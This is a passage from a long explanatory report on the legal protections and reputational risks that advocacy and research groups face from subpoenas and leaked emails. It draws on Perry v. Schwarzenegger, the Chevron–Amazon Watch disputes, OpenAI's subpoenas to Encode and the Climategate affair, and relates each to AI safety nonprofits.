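In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to private, internal messages about forming strategy and messaging among the "core group" of people who do that work. The privilege does not cover what a campaign sends to the public, to groups of voters or even to individuals to persuade, recruit or motivate them. The judges attached as an example a letter in which one of Proposition 8's official sponsors urged "friends" to work for its passage. A court can let a campaign black out names in such material, but not withhold the contents.

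A court soon applied these limits to the other side. Proposition 8's sponsors had subpoenaed three organizations that campaigned against the measure, none of which was a party to the lawsuit. One of them, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argued that its messages were irrelevant because voters had rejected them. In *Perry et al v. Schwarzenegger et al*, magistrate judge Spero (2010) replied that the rejected arguments were part of the information voters had when they voted. He ordered the groups to produce documents containing arguments for or against the measure, except for privileged documents.

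He was fairly generous about who belonged to a core group. For Equality California, he accepted the whole list of board members and several dozen staff who had worked on strategy. For other groups, he accepted outside consultants, including fundraisers with a significant role in strategy. But he wanted some evidence of what each person did. He excluded most members of one committee from the core group of the groups' joint campaign because the sworn statement named them without describing their roles.

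Spero then ruled that the privilege didn't cover messages between separate organizations. That would be a serious gap for AI safety groups, which often work together. Encode and The Midas Project, for example, could have protected their internal emails about the open letter they organized, but not their emails to each other.

The Ninth Circuit cast doubt on this ruling a month later without overturning it. *Defendant-Intervenors' Reply in Support of Motion to Strike/Reconsider* (Cooper, Thompson, Nielson and colleagues, 2010), a brief for Proposition 8's sponsors, quotes the judges as calling it "questionable" to say that the privilege could never apply to a political association spanning several organizations. The ACLU of Northern California announced this as a victory for coalitions, but said it had handed over its documents because the production order still stood and a further appeal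 would have delayed the marriage case. Coalition emails therefore have some protection in the Ninth Circuit, but a group would need to show that the people on them were planning strategy together.

Spero did limit the work involved. The organizations had to review only electronic documents containing at least one of six search terms, such as "Prop 8", and Equality California had to search only its central email server. He also agreed to hear the sponsors' motion even though they filed it more than a month after the local deadline, which fell a week after discovery closed. So when OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote that discovery had closed, Encode could be fairly confident, but not certain, that the matter was over.

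### Chevron against Amazon Watch

The closest precedent for OpenAI's subpoenas comes from a dispute over oil pollution in Ecuador. In February 2011 an Ecuadorian court ordered Chevron to pay $18.2 billion to plaintiffs represented by an American lawyer, Steven Donziger. Chevron sued Donziger and others in New York under a federal racketeering law, alleging that they had won by bribing judges and ghostwriting expert reports, and had tried to extort the company with a pressure campaign in the United States.

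Chevron subpoenaed documents from Amazon Watch, which was not a defendant, and demanded sworn testimony from the nonprofit's executive director. Its theory was that Donziger's side had used the group as a mouthpiece. OpenAI had much the same theory about Musk and his supposed allies.

Chevron asked for all documents about any protest, rally, march, petition or social media activity concerning the company. It also wanted everything on six named campaigns, and on shareholder actions going back to at least 2005. Another request covered more than 60 websites and accounts, including one of Amnesty International's. The executive director would have had to testify about the group's contacts with journalists, other nonprofits, stock analysts, artists and filmmakers.

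In *Chevron Corp. v. Donziger* (2013), Magistrate Judge Cousins quashed both subpoenas. He relied on sworn statements from two employees who helped set Amazon Watch's strategy. One wrote that colleagues would stop brainstorming and speaking openly, supporters would stop signing petitions, and communities in the Amazon would stop reporting abuses if they thought Chevron might find out. The other, who coordinated the group's work in Ecuador, said that people had followed, photographed and filmed him. Cousins held that these statements were enough to show a chilling effect.

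Chevron argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech that furthers a fraud. Its lawyer conceded at the hearing that no court had ever denied a pressure campaign First Amendment protection for this reason. Cousins found that even if Amazon Watch had been Donziger's mouthpiece, nothing suggested that it had done more than advocate. He wrote that Chevron had shown only that the group had been very critical of the company's operations in Ecuador.

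Cousins was also reluctant to decide for himself what counted as fraud in a New York case that he knew only through this dispute. The judge in that case, Lewis Kaplan, had found probable cause to believe that Donziger's side had committed fraud on five specific occasions, none of which involved Amazon Watch or the pressure campaign. Cousins used those five occasions to decide what was highly relevant, and documents about shareholder resolutions and Twitter accounts did not qualify. He called the requests "egregiously overbroad" and noted that Chevron had other sources, including a law firm that Kaplan had just ordered to hand over its files.

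Fox Business' *Judge rejects Chevron subpoena of advocacy group in Ecuador case* reported that Cousins had said at the hearing, "I must err on the side of protecting the First Amendment activity". But he gave Chevron two weeks to serve narrower subpoenas, provided it could tie them to facts it had already established with reasonable certainty, and warned that he would impose sanctions if the new ones were no better. He imposed none for the original subpoenas, because Chevron had negotiated with Amazon Watch and taken some steps to meet its objections. Chevron therefore paid nothing, even though the group had clearly won after ten briefs and a hearing.

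### Chevron and the activists' email accounts

Chevron had more success when it subpoenaed the activists' email providers instead of the activists. In September 2012 it subpoenaed Google, Yahoo and Microsoft for data about more than 100 accounts. It wanted the account holders' names, phone numbers and billing details, and nine years of IP logs, which record when and from what network location someone used an account. It didn't ask for the emails themselves.

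A company can't get emails from Google or Yahoo with a civil subpoena, because the Stored Communications Act bars such providers from disclosing the contents of stored messages. The company has to ask the people who wrote or received them. But the law allows providers to give private parties information about an account and its use.

Cousins also decided the Google and Yahoo dispute, four months after his Amazon Watch ruling. This time he rejected every constitutional argument, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Quash Subpoenas* (2013). He reasoned that logging in to an email account is not speech, and that many of the objectors were hardly anonymous, since their addresses contained their names. He also found that the objectors had no privacy interest in data they had voluntarily given to Google or Yahoo.

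The claim of associational privilege failed for a different reason. The objectors were former interns, environmentalists, journalists and bloggers who did not claim to belong to one group. They had argued that Chevron's subpoenas were so broad that they covered people with no connection to Donziger or to environmental advocacy. That was a good argument against the subpoenas' scope, but it undercut their claim that Chevron was exposing an association.

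Cousins's reasoning about the data is hard to accept in full. Nine years of IP logs can show where someone lived, when they traveled and perhaps whom they visited. Kaplan, who was unsympathetic to the activists, acknowledged that the data might let Chevron make inferences about some users' personal and professional relationships, according to an Amazon Watch account of his order on the Microsoft subpoena. Under *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, a judge is supposed to consider whether disclosure would deter protected activity, whatever type of information is involved. Cousins quoted that principle but did not apply it to the logs, because he had already decided that there was no expressive association to deter.

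Most of the people who objected won anyway, on ordinary relevance grounds. Cousins asked what connected each account to the alleged fraud. Chevron's evidence about one supposed intern was that she had just joined Twitter and didn't know how to use it. Its evidence about another person showed only that she enjoyed hiking and reading. He quashed the requests for both, and for the author of an article critical of Chevron. He also protected someone at Amazon Watch who had once emailed Donziger about a press release, writing that merely being associated with the group didn't make a person complicit in fraud.

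Cousins allowed the requests where Chevron had emails showing real involvement. One was for the account of Amazon Watch's Ecuador coordinator, whose sworn statement had helped defeat the subpoena in April. Chevron had an email in which Donziger told him not to let a reporter know how closely they cooperated. An epidemiologist also lost, because he had written a short report that was apparently attached to one of the disputed expert reports in Ecuador. For these accounts, Cousins asked whether the data might lead to admissible evidence, a looser standard than the current wording of Rule 26.

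Chevron won its request for data on thirty-three other accounts by default. The objectors tried to speak for these account holders too, but Cousins held that people could object only to requests for their own data. Some of the owners may never have seen the notice from Google or Yahoo, or may not have read English, but this didn't change his mind because others had overcome the same obstacles.

*In Long-Fought Victory for Anonymous Email Users* (Amazon Watch, 2014) gives the objectors' side's account of what happened next. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked disclosure for six of the seven accounts still in dispute. Kaplan, who was also hearing the Microsoft dispute, ordered Microsoft to hand over its data at once, before an appeals court could consider the question. In April 2014, as arguments in both appeals approached, Chevron withdrew the Google and Yahoo subpoenas for these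 clients. By then it had data on five of their 37 accounts, and it agreed to keep the data confidential.

Judge Cousins thus reached quite different results within a few months in two disputes from the same Chevron lawsuit. Amazon Watch was an organized group protecting its own private deliberations, and it had sworn statements about what disclosure would do to them. The account holders were scattered individuals trying to protect data that Google and Yahoo already held. In both disputes, though, Cousins looked for evidence connecting a particular person or document to a particular fraud, and Chevron usually lost when it could show only that someone opposed it.

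### Unpublished research

An AI safety group may also hold test results, interview notes or drafts unrelated to campaign strategy. Some courts give unpublished research and confidential sources limited protection under a researcher's privilege, but other judges may not accept it.

Rule 45 is a more dependable starting point. A judge may quash a subpoena that would reveal confidential research. A judge may also quash one that demands the opinions of an expert neither side has hired, if the opinions come from a study neither side requested and don't describe the specific events in dispute. Suppose a research institute has unpublished tests of how easily a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and someone suing the chatbot's maker over a death wants to see them. The institute could argue that it never studied the conversation at issue and shouldn't have to work for either side for free.

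Despite this protection, the judge can order production if the party that issued the subpoena shows a substantial need that it can't otherwise meet without undue hardship, and ensures that the researchers receive reasonable compensation. A unique dataset is therefore harder to protect than one that somebody else could recreate. A researcher who had tested the system and behavior at issue would also be in a weaker position than one with general findings about AI.

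### Two of OpenAI's requests to Encode

Two of OpenAI's requests to Encode show the difference between a defensible request and an excessive one. OpenAI asked for everything about actual, contemplated or potential gifts from Musk, and for everything about SB 53, the California AI bill. The following is analysis, not a court ruling, and assumes that a court in the Ninth Circuit would decide both requests.

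| Question | Musk's money | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to a claim or defense? | Probably: secret payments would support OpenAI's story of a campaign by Musk | Only where Musk was involved |
| Proportional? | Probably: few documents, if any | No: months of messages with many people |
| Likely chilling effect? | Modest: it concerns one possible donor | Strong: it exposes planning on a pending bill |
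| Highly relevant? | Arguable | No |
| Carefully tailored? | Mostly, but "contemplated" gifts go too far | No |
| Unavailable elsewhere? | Doubtful: Musk should know whom he paid | No, for anything involving Musk; OpenAI has no need for the rest |

The SB 53 request is much easier to resist. OpenAI's counterclaims were about Musk's bid for the company, and a nonprofit's views on whistleblower protections have no bearing on whether that bid was a sham. A demand for all documents about a bill also closely resembles Chevron's demand for all documents about protests. A judge would probably strike the SB 53 request or narrow it to documents about Musk's involvement.

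Encode would do better to lead with relevance than with the First Amendment, because the relevance argument applies to every message, whoever received it. The First Amendment argument may be weaker for many of the messages Nathan Calvin wanted to protect, because they were with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, who were not part of Encode's core group. Calvin could answer that the Ninth Circuit quoted with approval a Kansas decision that had counted trade associations' actual lobbying among the protected material, and that Cousins gave weight to the fear that outsiders would stop confiding in Amazon Watch.

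The request about Musk's money was harder to refuse because it was relevant to the counterclaims and easy to answer. Encode could object to searching for every "contemplated" gift, since that might expose an internal discussion about whether to approach Musk. It could also object that OpenAI had no established facts suggesting such payments, since Cousins had required roughly that kind of factual basis from Chevron.

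Encode's best argument would be that OpenAI should ask Musk for the documents. Mealey's *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025) reported that a magistrate judge found him responsible in July 2025 for producing his business emails from across his companies. OpenAI had also subpoenaed two of his close associates, Shivon Zilis and Jared Birchall, whom it named in its requests to Encode as people who might have acted for him. But this argument has limits, because OpenAI could have argued that these better sources were stalling. It told the court in early September that neither Zilis nor Birchall had fully complied, though both said they were doing so, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk associates Zilis, Birchall must produce documents as depositions loom* (2025).

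An objection about timing would have helped Encode more. OpenAI wanted evidence about Musk's funding largely to support its counterclaims, so after the magistrate judge postponed discovery into the bid, as Koenig reported, Encode could have asked to postpone its part too.

A likely compromise is a short sworn statement about whether Encode had received money from Musk. In what he called an amateur legal analysis, thezvi didn't fault OpenAI for asking about Musk's money but thought the SB 53 request was the worst of the nine requests.

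OpenAI's separate demand for all of Encode's funders would have raised a stronger First Amendment objection than either, because it resembles Alabama's demand for the NAACP's membership lists.

### The lawsuit over slowing AI development

A newer lawsuit could put AI safety groups in a harder position. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

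The alleged agreement took place largely in public. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs say the coordination began to take shape months earlier. They cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

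Huamani's report, from the day after the filing, mentions no subpoenas to outside groups. It was probably too early for any, since the two sides normally have to meet and plan discovery before either can demand documents. The idea that AI safety groups might receive subpoenas in this case is therefore an inference, but a plausible one. Rivals can lawfully make similar decisions on their own, so the plaintiffs need evidence that these companies agreed with each other. If a nonprofit had helped to draft a joint statement, carried proposals between companies or hosted a meeting where their employees discussed a slowdown, its emails could be evidence of an agreement. The companies might want the same emails to show that there was none.

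Those emails would be much harder to withhold than Encode's messages about SB 53. They would bear on the central question in the lawsuit, and a message to an employee of Anthropic or Google would normally fall outside the nonprofit's core group. The nonprofit could still argue that the plaintiffs should get the messages from the four companies, which have their own copies and far larger legal budgets.

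The group would have a stronger claim to withhold its internal memos about how to persuade the companies, because the Ninth Circuit protected that kind of private strategy. Files about lobbying the government should also be easier to protect. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for AI regulation. That makes it difficult for them to argue that a nonprofit's work on a bill is evidence of the alleged agreement.

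## What happens once private emails are public?

In November 2009, someone posted 1,073 stolen emails from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU), a small group at the University of East Anglia that studies past and present temperatures. Critics said the emails proved that scientists had faked global warming. The inquiries that followed found no fraud, but they concluded that one graph was misleading and that CRU had resisted legitimate requests for information. The most damaging emails discussed deleting other emails. Surveys suggest that the affair somewhat reduced trust in climate scientists, mostly among conservatives, although the wider public soon stopped looking it up.

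Three scientists together wrote 431 of the emails: Phil Jones, CRU's director; Keith Briffa, its tree-ring expert; and Michael Mann of Pennsylvania State University. All three had been lead authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarizes climate science for governments.

### Requests for CRU's data

CRU combined thermometer readings from national weather services into a record of temperatures over land. Skeptics wanted the raw readings and a list of the weather stations to check it. In 2004 Jones told a colleague that he and Mann weren't sending anything to Steve McIntyre, a persistent Canadian critic. His main reason, among several, was that "he'll distort and misuse them". Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010), whom the university had commissioned to examine the scientists' conduct, quoted this email in *The Independent Climate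 Change E-mails Review* but said they were not suggesting that the accusation was correct.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act took effect in January 2005, and from then on CRU needed a legal reason to refuse requests for information. The first formal request, in 2007, was for the raw data and the list of stations. The university replied that the data was available on other websites. The requester answered that two huge datasets were useless without the list. On appeal, the university promised to send the list, but did so only about six months later, after another reminder.

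CRU received only seven formal requests between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2009. Then about 60 arrived in five days, starting on July 24, 2009. Most were for the confidentiality agreements that, according to the university, prevented it from sharing some countries' data. The requests were clearly coordinated, with people asking about different groups of countries. One sender forgot to fill in the template and requested agreements with "[insert 5 or so countries that are different from ones already requested]".

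The university told Parliament that these requests were overwhelming for a unit with three full-time academics. Richard Thomas, Britain's Information Commissioner until that June, didn't think 61 requests was a huge number, according to *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, 2010). Lord Lawson, a former Conservative minister and prominent skeptic, told the committee that CRU had brought the requests on itself by evading the first few.

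The dates support Lawson. Russell and colleagues also concluded that CRU had helped create the conditions for the campaign by being unhelpful earlier. But they worried that similar campaigns could overwhelm other small research units, whatever their conduct. They asked the Information Commissioner for guidance on handling such campaigns.

### The theft and its immediate effects

The thief copied the emails from a backup server. The university learned of the breach on November 17, after someone hacked RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, and uploaded the files there. Two days later an anonymous commenter on a skeptic blog linked to the files, calling them "a random selection of correspondence, code, and documents". Newspapers reported the story the next day, and the university had no statement ready. United Nations climate talks opened in Copenhagen less than three weeks later.

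Someone probably chose the emails deliberately. The files were less than 0.3% of what was on the server, and Russell and colleagues presumed the emails had been picked to support a particular view. The team tried to examine the rest of the server to see what was missing, but there was too much material and the police were still investigating.

Jones told Parliament that the published emails were a tenth of 1% of those he had written. The Commons committee calculated that this meant about a million emails, and suggested that releasing all of them would have reduced suspicion. This was a strange suggestion to make to the victim of a theft, especially since the emails involved many other people. But it shows how hard a selective leak is to answer, because the missing context is usually in messages that are still private.

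Police closed their investigation in July 2012 without identifying anyone. They said the attack had come over the internet and that they had no evidence that anyone at the university was involved.

Jones stepped aside as director on December 1, 2009, while the university's review went on. He and other climate scientists received abusive and threatening messages. The leak also led to more demands for information. CRU got another 41 requests in the last weeks of 2009, mostly about the stolen emails. In 2010, Virginia's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, demanded Mann's old files from the University of Virginia.

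### "Mike's Nature trick" and "hide the decline"

The most famous email, sent on November 16, 1999, was about a graph. Jones told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" of adding thermometer readings to the end of each series. The readings started in 1981 for most of the series, but "from 1961 for Keith's to hide the decline". Mike was Mann and Keith was Briffa. The journal *Nature* had published a reconstruction of past temperatures by Mann and two co-authors in 1998.

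Few places have thermometer records from before about 1850, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from proxies such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. For trees, they measure the width of each ring or the density of its wood. They work out how those measurements relate to temperature in years with thermometer readings, then apply the same relationship to older rings.

One of Briffa's series estimated temperatures from the density of tree rings. Its estimates matched thermometers well from the late 19th century until 1960. After that, thermometers showed warming while the tree-ring estimates fell. This mismatch, known as the divergence problem, affects only some sets of trees, and nobody fully understands it. Skeptical Science's *Mike's Nature trick hide the decline* mentions drought and global dimming, a reduction in the sunlight reaching the ground, as possible causes.

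Jones was preparing a graph of the past thousand years for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) report. He did two things to the data:

- He added thermometer readings from 1981 onward to the other reconstructions. This was the "trick".
- He cut Briffa's series off after 1960 and continued it with thermometer readings. This hid the "decline".

As a result, every line rose at the end, including the one based on trees that had stopped tracking the warming.

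Many people thought "the decline" meant a fall in global temperatures, and Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, and Senator Jim Inhofe both used the phrase that way. But thermometers were showing record highs when Jones wrote the email, and he was adding their readings to the graph. The word "trick" was not much of a scandal either. Jones said he meant the best way of doing something, and Lawson accepted that explanation when the Commons committee asked him about it.

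Critics had a better argument about what the graph left out. One of the reconstructions did not match thermometer readings in the late 20th century, but the graph made it look as if several independent reconstructions agreed with them. The trees are mainly used to estimate temperatures before thermometers existed, and if they missed the warming after 1960, they might also have missed a warm period in the Middle Ages. Lawson told the committee that a normal person would take the mismatch as a sign that the trees were "not all that reliable".

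CRU replied that it had never kept the problem secret. Briffa had published a paper about it in *Nature* in 1998, and CRU's scientists had discussed it in later work. The Commons committee thought this clearly refuted the charge of conspiracy, and described "hide the decline" as shorthand for discarding data known to be wrong.

The committee was right about the conspiracy, but it described the data too generously. The tree-ring measurements weren't wrong, but they had stopped being a good guide to temperature for reasons nobody understood, and that was worth telling readers. People who see only the cover of a WMO report won't learn about the problem from a journal.

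Jones had been more open about a similar cut the year before. *The Original Hide-the-Decline* (2014), a post on McIntyre's blog Climate Audit, points out that the caption in Jones's 1998 article said the tree-ring data showed a decline "unrelated to temperature" and that the curve ended at 1940. This makes the WMO graph harder to excuse, since Jones knew how to disclose such a cut, but it also makes it less likely that he was trying to keep the decline secret.

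Russell and colleagues went further than the committee and called the graph misleading. They did not object to cutting off a series or joining it to thermometer data, but thought both steps should have been explained in the graph, its caption or the text. The caption said only that the graph used proxies "along with historical and long instrumental records".

They also relied partly on the graph's "iconic significance". The scientists at RealClimate (2010) objected that the graph was completely obscure until the leak, and that they knew of no blog that had mentioned it before then. That is a reasonable argument against calling it an icon. But a similar figure had appeared in the IPCC's 2001 report, which was much more important, and a graph can mislead even if few people look at it.

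### Emails about peer review

Other emails seemed to show the scientists keeping their critics out of journals. In June 2003, Briffa, then editor of the journal *Holocene*, appeared to ask for a rejection when he told a reviewer that he needed "a hard and if required an extensive case for rejecting" a paper.

Briffa gave the inquiry the rest of the correspondence. Ten months before that email, another reviewer had advised rejection, with detailed criticisms. Briffa was chasing the second reviewer, who was very late. When the second review turned out milder than the first, Briffa apologized to the authors for the delay and offered a possible fast track to publication if they could deal with the comments. Russell and colleagues found no evidence that Briffa had subverted peer review.

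In 2003 the journal *Climate Research* published a paper by Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas arguing that recent warmth was not unusual. Jones wrote that he would have nothing more to do with the journal "until they rid themselves of this troublesome editor". All four reviewers had let the paper through, but several of the journal's editors resigned in protest, and its publisher admitted that the journal should have asked for revisions. Russell's team considered the reaction understandable. A boycott is a legitimate response to a bad editorial decision, but trying to get an editor removed looks like pressure, even if the paper was poor.

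In 2004 Jones told Mann that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". Jones later told the Commons committee he had only meant that he did not think the papers were very good, but the email is hard to read that way. His better defense was that he could not have kept them out alone. Russell and colleagues consulted the IPCC's review editors and found that large groups of scientists shared responsibility for the text, so neither Jones nor Briffa could determine what it said.

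### What the inquiries examined

Eight committees looked into the affair, and none found fraud or scientific misconduct. Four of them dealt most directly with the scientists who wrote the emails.

| Inquiry | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons committee, March 2010 | CRU's sharing of data and handling of information requests | No sign of a conspiracy or of subverting peer review; a culture of withholding information, which the university had supported |
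| Oxburgh panel, April 2010 | Whether 11 CRU papers were an honest and justified reading of the data | No misconduct |
| Penn State, summer 2010 | Mann's conduct | Cleared him |
| Russell review, July 2010 | The scientists' honesty, rigor and openness | Honesty and rigor "not in doubt"; a misleading graph and a consistent lack of openness |

Penn State announced its result the week before Russell's team reported, according to Vergano, in *Probe clears scientists in 'Climategate'*.

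The Commons committee's best evidence for CRU's findings came from outside CRU. American government scientists had reached similar conclusions using similar thermometer data but their own methods, and so had two groups using satellites. The committee concluded that CRU's results would be credible even if CRU had published neither its data nor its methods. An AI safety group whose main finding comes from one unpublished test of one model could not make the same argument.

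But in UK Parliament's *Climate science 'must become more transparent'* (2010), the committee of MPs still called on climate scientists to publish their raw data and detailed methods. Jones had admitted to them that CRU did not release the computer code and data behind every paper, because this was not standard practice in the field. "Maybe it should be standard practice," he added.

The leak also exposed some of CRU's code to scrutiny. John Graham-Cumming, a professional programmer, told the committee that it had obvious bugs and was poorly documented. Jones replied that the leaked code came from a different project and had nothing to do with the global temperature record. Once outsiders could examine the code that did produce the record, Graham-Cumming found a bug in that too, though he doesn't seem to have shown that it changed the results much.

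Skeptics did not accept the inquiries. Montford argued in *Climategate Inquiries* that all three British inquiries were hurried, had unclear terms of reference and did too little to ensure their independence. He also objected that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had let CRU suggest which of its own papers the Oxburgh panel should read.

Some of this was fair. The university announced the Oxburgh panel's members on March 22, 2010, and the panel reported 23 days later. The university had also set up both inquiries into its own staff and chosen their leaders. The vice-chancellor had told MPs that the panel would "reassess the science", but it did not set out to do that. Russell's team offered no opinion on whether the science was valid, although it downloaded raw temperature data to show that anyone could do their own analysis. In January 2011 the Commons committee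 itself concluded that the university's two inquiries had not been transparent enough and had failed to investigate some important questions properly, according to Times Higher Education's *Climategate inquiries criticised* (2011).

These are good reasons to doubt that the inquiries were thorough, but much weaker reasons to think that CRU faked its temperature record, which other groups had reproduced.

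### The emails about deleting emails

In February 2005, Jones told Mann that two critics had been trying to get CRU's station data for years. If they ever heard about Britain's new Freedom of Information Act, he wrote, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". Read alone, this could be a bad joke, but the emails from 2008 are harder to explain that way.

David Holland, a British critic, had asked for all the emails that Briffa and his colleague Tim Osborn had sent or received about a chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report. On May 9, 2008, Jones forwarded the request to Mann and others, adding, "We think we've found a way around this." On May 29 he asked Mann to "delete any emails you may have had with Keith [Briffa]" about the report. He said Briffa would do the same, and asked Mann to pass the message to another scientist.

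That December, Jones told colleagues about a separate request under Britain's data protection law, which lets people ask for information held about them. A Canadian could pay £10 to see whatever Jones had written about him. But Jones said he had little left, because about two months earlier he had "deleted loads of emails". A week later, he said the university's information officer had told him not to delete emails except to keep his mailbox manageable.

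Russell and colleagues thought it likely that many of the deleted emails survived on the backup server and became public through the leak. They found that the university's central staff had not realized how extensive the backups were, even though the server was in their building. If the staff had known, they might have challenged CRU when it said it no longer had something.

Section 77 of the Freedom of Information Act makes it a crime, punishable by a fine, to destroy or conceal a record in order to prevent the release of information that a requester is entitled to. On January 22, 2010, the Deputy Information Commissioner, Graham Smith, said that the university had not dealt with Holland's requests as the law required, but that it was too late to consider a prosecution. Another law required prosecutors to act within six months of the offense. The deadline for any offense committed in May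 2008 was therefore November 2008, a year before the leak.

The university complained that Smith had told a journalist this before investigating or hearing its side. Smith's office refused to retract the statement, saying that the elements of an offense "may have been found here", but accepted that it had not yet put any alleged breaches to the university. So the Commissioner never established that Jones or anyone else had committed a crime. He closed that part of the case because of the time limit, without clearing them.

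The Commons committee said that Smith's office had claimed more than it could substantiate. But it also found evidence on the face of the emails that CRU had broken the law, and called it unsatisfactory to leave the matter unresolved because of a six-month deadline. It wanted the government to review that limit, since investigators will rarely discover a deleted record so quickly.

Russell's team then gave a muddled answer to the most important question. It found "clear incitement to delete e-mails" but said it had seen no attempt to delete anything already requested. Jones's email to Mann came 20 days after Jones had forwarded Holland's request, and it asked people to delete messages on the same subject. The emails don't prove that Briffa deleted anything, or that Holland would have had a legal right to see it. But Jones's email appears to have been at least an attempt to get requested messages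 deleted.

The university did face some consequences. According to IT Pro's *ICO targets University for FOI procedures*, the Information Commissioner made it sign an undertaking to improve how it handled requests, the first time he had used this power over freedom of information. In another case, Dr. Keiller asked for climate data that Jones had emailed to Georgia Tech. Jones admitted deleting the email, and the Commissioner accepted that the university probably no longer held the data. A tribunal disagreed and ruled that the university should disclose a backup copy, Out-Law reported.

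### The effect on public opinion

Russell's team wrote that the leak had reduced global confidence in climate science. Two kinds of study tested roughly this claim, and their results seem to contradict each other.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) reports that in nationally representative surveys of Americans, belief in climate change, concern about its risks and trust in scientists all fell significantly between 2008 and 2010. The later survey took place in December 2009 and January 2010, within weeks of the leak, according to a working paper based on it.

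The researchers concluded that Climategate had significantly reduced both belief in global warming and trust in scientists. Trust fell mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source of information about global warming.

Comparing the 2008 and 2010 surveys cannot cleanly separate the effect of the emails on the total decline from the effects of other changes in that period. The economy did badly, a new president and Congress took office, the media paid less attention to climate change, and the winter weather was unusual. Leiserowitz and colleagues considered all of these as possible explanations.

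Jon Krosnick, a public opinion researcher at Stanford, doubted there had been much damage. In Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that climategate has had limited impact*, he accused scientists of overreacting and said a sharp fall in their reputation since his 2009 survey was very unlikely. But this was a prediction based on 30 years of experience, and he acknowledged that a fall was possible in theory.

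William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith measured attention rather than opinion, using ten years of Google searches. They found that news about the emails produced bursts of interest that soon faded. Searches for "global warming hoax" were less common in the year after Climategate and an error about Himalayan glaciers in an IPCC report than in the year before, according to Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014). Goldsmith took this to suggest that climate skepticism had not changed in the long term.

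The data can't support that conclusion. Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can't reveal about climate skepticism* points out the study's own caveat that searches do not reveal changes in opinion. Someone who searches for "global warming hoax" may believe global warming is a hoax or may be looking for a rebuttal. Someone who has already decided that scientists are dishonest has no need to keep searching.

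Both studies can therefore be right. Most people could have lost interest within weeks, while a smaller group already inclined to distrust climate scientists came to trust them less. The surveys came too soon after the leak to show how long that loss of trust lasted, and the searches can't show it either.

Some evidence suggests that committed critics did not move on. In *Conspiratory fascination versus public interest*, Lewandowsky (2014) responded to Anderegg and Goldsmith's study by comparing Google data with the content of skeptic blogs. The public's interest had been brief, but the bloggers' fascination was still growing almost five years later, as DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) reported. For a group in a similar position, leaked emails might matter a great deal to the people who send subpoenas and records requests, even if the average voter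 cares little about them.

### Which kinds of passage did the damage

Informal wording got the most attention, but most of it looked better in context. Besides "trick", critics seized on Briffa's use of "bodge", a British word for a clumsy repair. He meant an adjustment he had fully described in a 1992 paper. They also quoted Kevin Trenberth, an American climate scientist, who called it a "travesty" that researchers couldn't account for a lack of warming. He was complaining about poor monitoring of how energy moves through the climate system. Russell and colleagues cited research going back to the 1980s, which found that people write emails with fewer inhibitions than other documents and often use extreme language about ordinary things.

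"Hide the decline" did more lasting harm because the phrase referred to a real omission in something CRU's director had made for the public. Suppose an AI safety researcher writes to a colleague, "I dropped the runs where the model behaved, so the chart looks cleaner." The email will cause only brief embarrassment if the published chart explains which runs it includes. Otherwise, the critics have a point, and the researcher can't answer them by saying the email was informal.

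Contempt for critics was unpleasant but not misconduct in itself. Jones called one paper "garbage" and a fellow researcher "the mad Finn". After Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, a journal editor, accused CRU of possible fraud, Jones complained to her head of department, who sympathized but said he wanted to protect an academic's freedom to be contrary. Jones let the matter drop, and Russell's team called his response measured and restrained.

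The contempt was a bigger problem when it became a reason to refuse information. In December 2008, Jones wrote that he had persuaded university staff not to release material by showing them what McIntyre's blog was like. Once they understood "the types of people we were dealing with", he wrote, they became very supportive. The information officer denied behaving as Jones described. The Commons committee pointed out that people with hostile motives have the same right to information as anyone else. An email like this can therefore undermine even a refusal that had a good legal basis.

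Only the passages about avoiding disclosure looked worse with more context. The rest of Briffa's correspondence helped clear him over the *Holocene* paper, and CRU's publications made "hide the decline" look less like a conspiracy. But the date of Holland's request made Jones's email about deletion look more serious. CRU might well have been able to withhold some of what Holland wanted, since the law had more than 20 exemptions. By asking colleagues to delete their emails, Jones gave his critics evidence of a possible crime unrelated to whether the climate was warming.

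## How did the University of Virginia defeat Cuccinelli's demand for a climate scientist's files?

The University of Virginia won because it is part of the state. Ken Cuccinelli had demanded Michael Mann's files under a law that let him send such demands to any "person", and in 2012 the Virginia Supreme Court held that a state university is not a person under that law. A trial judge had already blocked the demand in 2010 because Cuccinelli had not said what fraud he suspected. A private AI nonprofit could not claim to be part of the state, but it might be able to object that a demand doesn't say what fraud is suspected. Neither court decided whether academic freedom protected the files.

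### What Cuccinelli wanted and why

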